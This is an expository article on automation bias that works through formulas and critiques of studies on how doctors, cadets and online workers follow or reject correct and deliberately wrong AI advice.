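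Monitoring a machine is also hard. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. If the machine works faster than the operator can follow, or uses more information, the operator cannot check each step and can only judge whether the result seems reasonable, which takes knowledge of the process. Petrov could doubt a missile alert partly because he knew how many checks a target had to pass.

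A new system can seem safer than it will be later, because its first supervisors learned the job by doing it themselves, while their successors may never have done it without the machine.

### Why a better machine's errors are harder to catch

As a machine improves, its users find fewer errors when they check and get less practice at taking over. The remaining errors may also be harder to recognise, because developers tend to fix the obvious ones first and cases that a good machine still gets wrong may well mislead people too. For example, a good translation program may produce a fluent sentence with the wrong dose in it, where a poor one would have produced nonsense that any nurse would question.

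A more accurate machine can do less harm even if its users become less vigilant. Suppose a machine makes 10,000 decisions and is wrong in 10 per cent of them, and its users let three-quarters of those errors through, so 750 do harm. If the error rate falls to 2 per cent, there are only 200 errors, and harm falls even if users catch none. But if the error rate falls only to 8 per cent and users become less vigilant and let 95 per cent of errors through, 760 do harm, slightly more than before. Loss of vigilance is most likely to cancel out small improvements in accuracy, and it matters more when the remaining errors are unusually harmful.

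### The accuracy of an advised person

The following formula gives the accuracy of a person who either accepts the machine's advice or sets it aside and judges the case alone:

accuracy = *m*[*a* + (1 − *a*)*h*₁] + (1 − *m*)(1 − *b*)*h*₀

Here *m* is the share of cases the machine gets right. The person accepts right advice with probability *a* and wrong advice with probability *b*. (The earlier formula for the joint failure rate used *a* for wrong advice.) The person's own accuracy is *h*₁ on cases the machine gets right and *h*₀ on cases it gets wrong.

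When the machine is right, the person can succeed by accepting its advice or by reaching the same answer alone. When it is wrong, the person can succeed only by setting the advice aside, which happens with probability 1 − *b*, and then judging the case correctly, which happens with probability *h*₀.

Suppose *m* = 0.90, *a* = 0.95, *b* = 0.60, *h*₁ = 0.85 and *h*₀ = 0.60. The results for 1,000 cases, rounded to whole numbers, are as follows.

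| | Person alone | Person with machine |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right (900 cases) | 765 right, 135 wrong | 893 right, 7 wrong |
| Machine wrong (100 cases) | 60 right, 40 wrong | 24 right, 76 wrong |
| Overall accuracy | 82.5% | 91.7% |

The advice raises the person's overall accuracy by about 9 percentage points, to slightly above the machine's own 90 per cent. But on the cases the machine gets wrong, the person's accuracy falls from 60 to 24 per cent.

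Overall accuracy treats every error as equally bad. In this example the advice prevents about 128 errors where the machine is right and adds 36 where it is wrong. If an error of the second kind costs *k* times as much as one of the first, the person alone does less harm when

36*k* > 128.25, or *k* > 3.56

The person is therefore safer without the machine if errors on cases the machine gets wrong do more than about 3.6 times as much harm as other errors. That could easily happen in medicine if a program trained mostly on common illnesses tends to miss a rare one that kills quickly.

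The averages in Skitka's flight experiment give a lower threshold. The automated aid prevented about 11 errors and added about 6, so errors on the 12 events it got wrong would need to be only about 1.8 times as harmful as the others to cancel its benefit. This figure is rough because any response to an unannounced event, even a wrong one, counted as noticing it.

The formula assumes that people are no more accurate than usual in the cases where they reject wrong advice. In practice they probably reject it more often when they know the answer. If all 40 rejections in the example came from the 60 cases the person would have judged correctly alone, the pair would get 40 of the machine's 100 wrong cases right instead of 24, and the threshold would rise from about 3.6 to 6.4. The threshold could also fall, because wrong advice may influence people who think they have rejected it.

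### Four measures and what they hide

The same behaviour can look rare or common depending on how researchers measure it. If a machine gives 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and a person accepts 60 of the wrong ones, that person has accepted a wrong recommendation in 60% of the cases where the machine erred, but in only 6% of all cases.

| Measure | Result in the example | What it hides |
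|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted, as a share of all cases | 6% | How often people accept wrong advice when they get it |
| Wrong advice accepted, as a share of wrong-advice cases | 60% | How rare such cases are, and how many the person would have got wrong anyway |
| Accuracy lost on wrong-advice cases, compared with no advice | 36 points | What the person gains when the advice is right |
| Weight of advice | Requires numerical estimates | Whether the advice was any good |

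Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used a strict version of the first measure in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images and then, after a two-week break, to repeat the task with an AI's estimates. They counted automation bias only when an expert's first estimate was on the correct side of a 25 per cent threshold but the AI's estimate and the expert's second estimate were both on the wrong side. This happened in about 7 per cent of all AI-assisted estimates.

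That total includes every estimate for which the AI was right, where this kind of error could not occur. If the AI had been wrong for a fifth of them, for instance, the same count would have been 35 per cent of the cases with wrong advice. The strict count also leaves out experts who were wrong both times. In the worked example, it would include only the 36 cases in which the person accepted wrong advice but would have been right alone, or 3.6 per cent of the total. A reader who compares that with the 60 per cent in the table might think the studies had tested very different people.

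Researchers can't always tell whether someone accepted the machine's advice. In a yes-or-no decision, a person who ignores the advice but makes the same mistake gives the same answer as someone who followed it. In the example, researchers who saw only the final answers would count 76 acceptances instead of 60.

The third measure, accuracy lost compared with no advice, avoids this problem but can mislead if the person's own skill declines. Suppose that after several years of using the machine, a person's unaided accuracy on the cases the machine gets wrong falls from 60 to 45 per cent. If he still accepts 60 per cent of wrong advice, his accuracy with the machine on those cases falls from 24 to 18 per cent. The measured loss shrinks from 36 to 27 points, although he has become worse both with and without the machine. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation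 in Human-AI Systems*, propose regular tests with the AI switched off to calculate how fast unaided performance changes. They have tried their measures only in a computer simulation.

Comparing people's decisions with and without advice also doesn't show how much better they could have used it. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley asked people whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, with or without a 93 per cent reliable aid. They compared the aided scores with the predictions of seven statistical models of how a person and an aid could decide together, because people with such aids often score below what an ideal combination would achieve. People can fall short of this ideal by rejecting good advice as well as by accepting bad advice, so a low score alone is not evidence of automation bias.

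Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the machine's:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 20 per cent tumour cells, sees the AI's estimate of 40 and settles on 30 has given the advice a weight of 0.5, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it completely. The weight is the same whether or not the advice helped. Her estimate improved if the true figure is 35, but if it is 20, she was exactly right at first and the advice moved her estimate over the 25 per cent threshold.

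Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30 per cent of the way towards advice on average, and a study of family doctors assessing cancer risk in which the average weight was 0.54. Neither figure shows whether people moved too far. If the two estimates have independent errors and neither tends to be too high or too low, the most accurate combination gives the advice a weight of

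*s*ₚ² / (*s*ₚ² + *s*ₘ²)

where *s*ₚ and *s*ₘ are the typical sizes of the person's and the machine's errors. The best weight is 0.5 if they are equally accurate. It is 0.8 if the machine's errors are typically half as large, so a doctor with a weight of 0.54 could be trusting a good machine too little.

The measure is also unreliable when the first estimate is close to the advice. If they are equal, the formula divides by zero. If someone starts at 40, receives advice of 41 and ends at 45, the weight is 5. Researchers often replace values above 1 with 1 and negative values with 0, which can hide strong reactions to the advice. Rosbach and colleagues also used a version based on absolute distances, which is always between 0 and 1. But with a first estimate of 20 and advice of 40, it gives 0.75 for final estimates of both 35 and 50, even though 50 is well past the advice.

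### Two comparison groups

To find out how many errors the machine caused, a study needs a randomly chosen group that judges the same cases without advice. In the worked example, people given wrong advice err in 76 of 100 cases and people without advice err in 40, so the advice accounts for 36 of the 76 errors.

Rosbach and colleagues instead compared each expert's answers with the same expert's earlier ones. This removes differences in skill between experts, but an expert's answers can also change without any advice. An expert who puts a borderline image at 24 per cent may put it at 27 per cent two weeks later. Some of the reversals they counted may have been of this kind, and a group that did the task twice without the AI would have shown roughly how many.

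A second comparison group should receive the same wrong advice from a person, because people also follow colleagues and experts, as most of Milgram's volunteers followed an experimenter. Suppose that people err in 70 of 100 cases when the wrong advice comes from a colleague. Advice from either source then adds at least 30 errors, and having a machine as the adviser adds only 6 more. If the colleague's advice led to 85 errors instead, people would still be relying on the machine too much, but less than on the colleague. A hospital that wants to know how much harm its software does needs only the unadvised group for comparison. It also needs the second group if it is choosing between software and a human consultant, or if it wants to know whether its doctors defer to machines in particular.

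The human advice should match the machine's in wording and in its known record of accuracy. Otherwise, people may just be following the adviser that seems more competent. The number of advisers also matters. In *Differences in Trust Between Human and Automated Decision Aids*, 126 participants had to choose the safest route for a military convoy after receiving conflicting suggestions from a person and an automated aid. This design can show which adviser people prefer when the two disagree, but not how often they would follow wrong advice from either one if they had no other advice.

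Even a study with both groups may understate the bias towards very reliable machines. Skitka's aid was wrong on 12 events out of 100, which gave students plenty of chances to learn that it made mistakes. A machine that is wrong once in 1,000 cases gives its users far fewer chances, and researchers would need about 100,000 decisions to observe 100 of its errors. To keep the experiment affordable, they usually plant errors more often than this, which may keep participants more alert than they would be at work.

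## Trials of wrong machine advice in medicine

The effect of wrong advice is easy to test on doctors because experts can settle the right answer to a mammogram or a written case beforehand. Researchers can then attach a wrong answer to some cases, tell the doctors a machine produced it, and count how many follow it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms.

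The radiologists had to give each mammogram a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed a new AI product had suggested a category for each image, but the AI was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
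|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. But every image came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how the radiologists would have done alone. If the right suggestions helped them, they would have scored below 80 per cent without any suggestions, and the wrong ones lowered their accuracy less than the table implies. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) adds that the simulated system was wrong far more often than tools in clinical use are, and that no patient depended on the readings.

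Experience made a bigger difference in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), in which nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI markings. On some scans the AI had marked a harmless structure as an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that can burst. Inexperienced readers rated 63 per cent of these scans unremarkable without the AI but only 23 per cent with it. The share fell from 60 to 47 per cent among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63 per cent among very experienced readers. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, so the unchanged figure for very experienced readers may be partly luck.

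Software can also mislead readers by failing to mark a cancer. In a study reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers found 71 per cent of a set of cancers without AI, but 39 per cent with an AI that had missed those cancers. Eye-tracking showed that they looked at the cancers less often and for less time with the AI, which fits the idea that omission errors begin with a failure to look. However, Sánchez notes that the study had only ten readers, all from the British health service, and that the researchers had deliberately included an unusual number of AI errors.

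### Errors planted in a chatbot's advice

Training is an obvious remedy for automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. It tested 44 doctors who had already completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The medical journal NEJM AI later published the trial.

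Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, got the recommendations unaltered, while the rest got versions with serious errors planted in three of the six cases. Three doctors who did not know which version each participant had received graded the answers, giving credit for the evidence and the proposed next steps as well as for the diagnosis.

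Doctors with the unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. The gap was 11.6 points, or 14.0 after statistical adjustment (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with the unaltered advice and 76.1 per cent with the flawed advice. Since the flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, the loss on those cases was probably about twice the average, or 23 to 28 points.

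The trial had no group without AI, so it shows only that doctors did worse with bad advice than with good advice. Their 73.3 per cent score is close to the 74 per cent that American doctors scored without AI in the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, but this doesn't show that the flawed advice did no harm, because the cases, marking and doctors were all different. The trial doesn't show that training is useless either. Sánchez points out that every participant had taken the course, and untrained doctors might have done much worse.

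### Whether a colleague would do the same damage

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who study how doctors reason, objected in a reply to the trial that wrong advice from a colleague has a similar effect. If so, the trial measured how doctors take advice in general, and "automation bias" is a misleading name for the effect. The trial can't show whether they are right, because none of its participants received wrong advice from a person.

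Sánchez cites an experiment that also supports the objection. Doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed to an AI for some and to a human expert for others. Both groups' diagnoses suffered to a similar extent, so these doctors were evidently no more susceptible to wrong advice when they thought it came from a machine.

Even if doctors treat advice from software and colleagues alike, a hospital deciding whether to install the software also has to consider how often they receive advice from each. Suppose a doctor accepts 60 per cent of wrong advice from either source. If she asks a colleague about 50 of her 1,000 cases and he is wrong 10 per cent of the time, she will accept wrong advice from him in 3 cases. If the software comments on all 1,000 cases and is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, it will give her 20 wrong answers, and she will accept 12 of them. The software will also give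 her far more right answers, so the larger number of accepted errors is not by itself a reason to prefer the colleague.

Two colleagues are also less likely to make the same mistake than two copies of one program are. So Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu seem to be right about the psychology, but a hospital cannot conclude that the software adds no risk of its own.

### Gains and losses in the same trial

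Anyone deciding whether to use a tool needs to know how many errors it prevents and how many it causes. Several trials in 2026 counted both, using real AI systems that made their own mistakes.

In the tumour-cell experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, AI advice led experts to correct some wrong verdicts but also to abandon some right ones. A verdict was whether an estimate fell above or below 25 per cent, the minimum that a common DNA test needs. The experts changed the verdict they had given alone to match the AI's in only 67 of 560 cases. They switched from right to wrong in 38 cases, or 7 per cent of the total, which were counted as automation bias, and from wrong to right in 29.

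By that count the AI did slightly more harm than good. Yet the experts' estimates were off by about 12.0 percentage points on average with the AI, compared with about 14.4 without it.

Both results can hold because one is the average error in the estimates, while the other counts only estimates that cross the 25 per cent threshold. Suppose an expert judges ten images. On nine of them, the AI's advice brings her estimate 5 points closer to the truth, but she was already on the right side of 25 per cent, so no verdict changes. On the tenth, the true share is 35 per cent. She first estimates 33, then lowers her estimate to 15 after seeing a much lower figure from the AI, so her error grows from 2 points to 20. Across all ten images, her estimates are 2.7 points closer to the truth on average, but the only verdict that changed went from right to wrong.

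The verdicts matter more if doctors use the estimate only to decide whether to run the DNA test. An estimate that is too high can lead them to test an unsuitable sample, and the test may then miss a mutation, resulting in the wrong treatment. Rosbach and colleagues consider underestimates generally less harmful. The difference between 38 and 29 is small enough to be chance. The round without AI always came first, so practice may explain some of the improvement in distance.

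Half of the estimates in each round had a ten-second countdown. The experts abandoned 19 correct verdicts with the countdown and 19 without it, but their estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without. The larger errors under time pressure are plausible because hurried experts also moved further towards the AI's figure in general, though 19 cases in each condition is very few.

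Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, found a much better balance. Eight pathologists at one hospital judged 658 cases twice, with and without an AI trained on lung tissue, in random order and four weeks apart, giving 5,264 pairs of readings. Accuracy rose from 83.2 per cent to 91.7 per cent with the AI.

| Without AI | With AI | Readings | Share |
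|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 4,327 | 82.2% |
| Wrong | Right | 477 | 9.1% |
| Right | Wrong | 32 | 0.6% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 428 | 8.1% |

The AI showed a wrong label in only 120 readings, or 2.3 per cent. In 93 of those 120, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong label. Most of these matches are weak evidence of automation bias, because in 81 of the 93 the same pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. In the other 12, the pathologist had been right alone and then adopted the AI's mistake.

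Those 12 can still represent a high rate of overreliance. The AI gave a wrong label in 120 readings, and the pathologists had been right without it in at most 39 of them. They therefore abandoned at least 31 per cent of the right answers that a wrong label could have changed. The total was small because the AI was seldom wrong and, when it was, the pathologists had usually been wrong without it too.

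The other 20 of the 32 losses did not involve adopting a wrong label, and the AI was right in nearly all of them. These losses and some of the 477 corrections may be ordinary changes of mind between two readings, but such changes can't explain why corrections were about 15 times as common as losses.

Most of the pathologists' errors in this trial came from rejecting good advice. They gave 460 wrong answers with the AI's help, and in about 366 of them the AI's label was right. If they had copied every label, they would have been right 97.7 per cent of the time instead of 91.7. Junior pathologists gained 12.5 points from the AI and senior ones only 4.4, partly because the senior ones had fewer errors to correct.

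The same people developed the AI and ran the trial. The AI's low error rate may also not carry over to other tasks. The trial did not include predicting from the main tumour whether the cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. When Guo and colleagues tested the AI on that task with new patients, it wrongly predicted spread in 95 of 300 patients whose lymph nodes were clear. Pathologists who had learned to trust the AI on the trial's four tasks might trust it too much on this one.

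### Citations that appear to support a wrong answer

Some medical chatbots now cite their sources so that doctors can check the answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested whether this works. They built CORA, an assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and answers with citations. They tested it with 46 doctors from 21 countries who work in dermatology.

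Each doctor answered 16 questions, first alone and then again after reading CORA's answer and its sources and judging whether each source supported that answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Doctors changed 110 of the 736 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

The doctors' use of the advice depended heavily on whether they thought a source supported it.

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
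|---|---|---|
| CORA right, doctor wrong at first: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, doctor right at first: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Checking the sources was sensible, because CORA was right on 93 per cent of questions where most of the doctors who rated them saw support for its answer, and on 66 per cent of the others. But a wrong answer passes this check if a real source appears to support it. The doctor may then trust the answer more than if there had been no source to check, and lose the doubt that would have protected the patient.

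It's less certain that the citations caused the difference. Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive sources at random, and the doctors judged the support themselves. A doctor who already found CORA's wrong answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. Wrong answers that seem well supported may also come up on harder questions, where doctors are less sure of themselves anyway. The figures of 35 and 92 per cent come from only 48 decisions in total.

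Chanda and colleagues say that the doctors did not show automation bias as usually described, because they rejected wrong advice in 65 per cent of the cases where they had been right. This uses the term narrowly, since people can give a machine too much weight in one kind of case without obeying it blindly in all of them. These doctors apparently gave it too much weight when a source looked supportive.

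Overall, though, the doctors trusted CORA too little. The published counts imply that it was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, or 12.5 per cent. If the doctors had copied every answer, they would have scored 87.5 per cent, about 5 points more than they did. CORA's advice might deserve less trust in a clinic, because the questions came from public collections that may have been in the underlying model's training data. On open-ended questions about newer case reports, CORA with a model of the same family, Llama 4, was right only 62 per cent of the time, although such questions are also harder.

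### Patients who contradict the label

A doctor who treats many patients can learn from their outcomes that an AI is wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors do so. In the first of two online experiments, 105 doctors treated 60 fictitious patients, one after another, for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as not very sensitive. The doctors chose whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

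The labels had no bearing on how well the drug worked. In both groups, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. Yet the doctors gave the drug to 89 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and to 56 per cent of the others. At the end they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the "highly sensitive" group and 51 for the other, when the correct rating was 50 for both.

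The doctors' own choices helped to make the labels look true. At those treatment rates, a typical doctor saw about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover, but only about 14 of the other 30. Counting all recoveries would suggest that the AI was right, but the recovery rate among treated patients was the same in both groups (about 19 out of 27 and 12 out of 17). Consistent with this, doctors who gave the drug to more of the "less sensitive" patients also rated it higher for them, although this correlation does not prove what caused the ratings.

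In the second experiment, with 118 other doctors, the drug had no effect, and 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still gave it to 78 per cent of one group and 37 per cent of the other, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, when the correct rating was zero. They could have discovered that the drug didn't work by leaving more of the "highly sensitive" patients untreated, but in real life a doctor who believes a drug works has good reason not to do that.

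Vinas and colleagues had no group without labels and no group that thought a person had assigned the labels, so the results don't show that the AI mattered. In 2025, the same researchers had found much the same pattern among ordinary internet users who were not told that the labels came from an AI. In the first experiment, doctors with a higher opinion of AI were not significantly more influenced. Both findings fit the view of Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu that the problem is not unique to machines. The doctors had no medical history, which they would usually have at work, and no warning that the labels were untested.

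### Why the results differ so much

The trials seem to disagree about whether wrong advice is a disaster or a minor nuisance.

| Trial | Participants | Share of advice that was wrong | Effect | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 30% of the last 40 suggestions, planted | 20–46% correct with wrong suggestions, 80–82% with right ones | None without suggestions |
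| Qazi and colleagues | 44 doctors with AI training | 50%, planted | Score of 73.3%, compared with 84.9% | Doctors with unaltered AI advice; none without AI |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts | Sizeable errors on about half of the images, real | 38 of 560 verdicts overturned, 29 repaired; estimates closer on average | Same experts without AI, always first |
| Guo and colleagues | 8 pathologists | 2.3%, real | 9.1% of readings corrected, 0.6% made worse | Same pathologists without AI, in random order |
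| Chanda and colleagues | 46 doctors in dermatology | 12.5%, real | 110 of 736 answers corrected, 23 overturned | Same doctors' first answers; no second attempt without AI |
| Vinas and colleagues | 105 and 118 doctors | All labels uninformative, planted | Drug rated 19 and 20 points better for the favoured group; true difference zero | None without labels |

Much of the disagreement disappears when the harm is split into three parts. The share of all cases in which a doctor gives up a right answer for the machine's wrong one is

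*e* × *q* × *g*

where *e* is the share of advice that is wrong, *q* is the share of those cases that the doctor would have got right alone, and *g* is the share of those right answers that the doctor gives up.

| | *e* | *q* | *g* | Right answers given up per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch, inexperienced radiologists | 30% | 80% | 75% | 180 |
| Dratsch, very experienced radiologists | 30% | 82% | 45% | 110 |
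| Chanda | 12.5% | 52% | 35% | 23 |
| Guo | 2.3% | 10–33% | 31–100% | 2 |

The first two rows probably overstate the loss, because they are based on the assumption that the radiologists would have done as well alone as they did with correct suggestions. The last row gives ranges because the published counts do not show how many of the pathologists who resisted a wrong label had also been right without the AI.

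The loss among inexperienced radiologists is about 80 times the loss in the lung trial. The simulated system gave wrong advice 13 times as often, which accounts for most of the difference. If it had been wrong in 1 per cent of cases instead of 30, the same radiologists would have given up about 6 right answers per 1,000 instead of 180, assuming they followed wrong suggestions just as often. They might have followed them more often if the system had been that reliable.

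The remaining factor of about six comes from *q* and *g* together. A researcher who plants errors can put them on cases that most doctors would get right. A real AI tends to fail on hard cases, which the doctor may well get wrong anyway. This was true of the pathologists in 81 of the 93 readings where they agreed with a wrong label. Planted errors therefore give doctors more chances to abandon a right answer. They are still useful for estimating *g*, the doctor's own susceptibility, which is hard to measure in a trial with very few machine errors.

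That susceptibility is considerable in all of these rows. Even with real AI, when the advice was wrong, doctors gave up roughly a third or more of the answers they would otherwise have got right. A hospital that replaced a tool wrong in 2 per cent of cases with one wrong in 10 per cent could not count on its doctors to correct all the extra errors.

None of the six trials followed real patients to see whether wrong advice harmed them. The Swedish MASAI screening trial comes closer, because a cancer that the software leaves unmarked and a radiologist then overlooks may be diagnosed before the next screening. Sánchez reports that such cancers appeared in 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened in the usual way. The difference could be due to chance, and the figures don't show how many cancers radiologists missed because the software had given a low score. But if the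 software's omissions had misled radiologists as badly as in the eye-tracking study, and nothing else had compensated, the AI group should have had more of these cancers.

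## Other evidence on following and rejecting machine advice

Most of the medical trials did not compare wrong advice from a machine with the same advice from a person. Researchers have made that comparison with military cadets, teachers and civil servants, and have usually found a small difference. Others have studied what happens when people reject a machine's advice, which can do as much harm as following it.

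### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under, who had attended university. Each participant saw ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. In most trials, an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random, and the adviser was described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

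On the five easier aircraft, the cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. The two groups rejected the AI's correct advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias but no less prone to algorithm aversion.

All four figures are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, and the AI was wrong in only about half of those trials. Kahn and colleagues also analysed 870 trials with wrong advice separately, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI. The adjusted rates of following that advice were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. These rates are about twice as high mainly because they exclude trials in which the AI was right.

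These rates probably understate the effect. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their count of 1,592 seems to include trials in which the two already agreed. If 702 people judged five aircraft each and received AI advice 45 per cent of the time, there would be about 1,580 trials with advice in total. Wrong advice can't mislead someone who has already made the same mistake, so including trials in which they already agreed would lower the rates. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the public 52 per cent, barely better than chance. If their first answers in the experiment were as accurate as in those rounds, wrong advice overturned roughly 10 per cent of the cadets' right answers and 35 per cent of the public's.

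The figures for rejected advice have the same problem. If the AI was right in half of the trials, both groups "rejected" its correct advice about nine times out of ten. Many of these people had presumably chosen the right answer and kept it. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The figures are therefore weak evidence of algorithm aversion in either group.

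Whether the adviser was a machine made little difference. Cadets changed 6.5 per cent of their answers after advice from the AI and 6.1 per cent after advice from the analyst, while the public changed 12.1 and 11.1 per cent. (The paper's summary tables give overall rates about twice as high, with no explanation.) Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not, whereas the public hardly distinguished between the two. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is generally sensible, but in this study the advisers described as well tested were right no more often than the others.

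The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, and ChatGPT came out in between. Kahn and colleagues rightly argue that recognising an aircraft is no different now, but people may have learned in those three years that AI makes mistakes. On balance, the public thought AI was more accurate than humans, and the cadets did not. The cadets had also volunteered and expected to command soldiers who use such systems. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education made the difference, but without a comparison group of untrained cadets, they can't separate the effect of education from that of the kind of person who goes to West Point.

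The public sample came from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024). People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little more knowledge were the most inclined to trust it too much, and the bias levelled off among those with the most knowledge. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand.

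In the comparison with the cadets, knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding, because the analysis tested for a steady rise or fall and could miss a bias that rises and then falls. Evidence about well-informed people is also limited. Only 25 of the 9,000 adults answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets.

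### When correcting the machine takes effort

People may also accept a wrong answer because correcting it is more work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports, though the researchers had chosen the figures themselves. Each worker checked ten figures, but only the last seven, four of which were wrong, counted towards the results. Some workers only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the right one.

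Workers who had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one accepted more wrong figures, which Bengio and colleagues cite as evidence on automation bias. But these workers also rejected fewer right figures, and their overall accuracy was no worse, at 68 per cent compared with 66 per cent for the other workers. The extra work apparently made them object less often, whether or not an objection was justified. An office that requires a written reason for every override might see the same effect. That would be an advantage if its software were almost always right, but dangerous if a missed error could lead to someone losing their home.

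Beck and colleagues also found that people who had favoured AI in a survey a week earlier accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate than sceptics. They suggest choosing reviewers with this in mind. But four of the seven suggested figures were wrong, so the experiment favoured suspicious reviewers. Rejecting every figure without reading it would have scored 57 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for accepting them all. If the AI had been wrong only once in 50 cases, reviewers who habitually rejected its suggestions would mostly have been rejecting correct ones.

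Many of the missed errors had little to do with trust in the AI. Workers caught 82 per cent of figures with a wrong digit and about 77 per cent of those copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of figures that broke one of the reporting rules, although the rules were at the bottom of the screen. Only 21 per cent handled one correct figure properly, because recognising it as correct took knowledge of how companies account for electricity. Workers who made these mistakes probably didn't know the right answer, and distrusting the AI would not have helped them find it. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no measurable difference.

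### "Cognitive surrender"

Beck's workers had to look at every suggestion, whereas chatbot users can choose whether to ask. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the classic puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5. Two-thirds of the participants could consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

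| | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Participants opened the chatbot for a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, but participants with access to it were more confident in their answers. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those without access.

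Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from deliberately giving a machine part of a task, as with a calculator. In their theory, AI has become a third system of thought alongside intuition and deliberation, and according to Wharton Executive Education (2026), they argue that it is just as influential as the other two. Ordinary automation bias would produce the same results, so explaining the experiments doesn't require such a large theory.

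The 80 per cent figure also exaggerates how often people gave up their own judgement. The chatbot's wrong answers were mistakes that people often make unaided, and participants without it solved fewer than half of the puzzles. Access to a wrong chatbot reduced the share solved by about 14 percentage points. If it had no effect when people left it closed, it reduced the share by about 27 points when they opened it. So in roughly a quarter of the cases where people consulted a wrong chatbot, they missed a puzzle they would otherwise have solved. Most of the others who followed it would probably have been wrong anyway.

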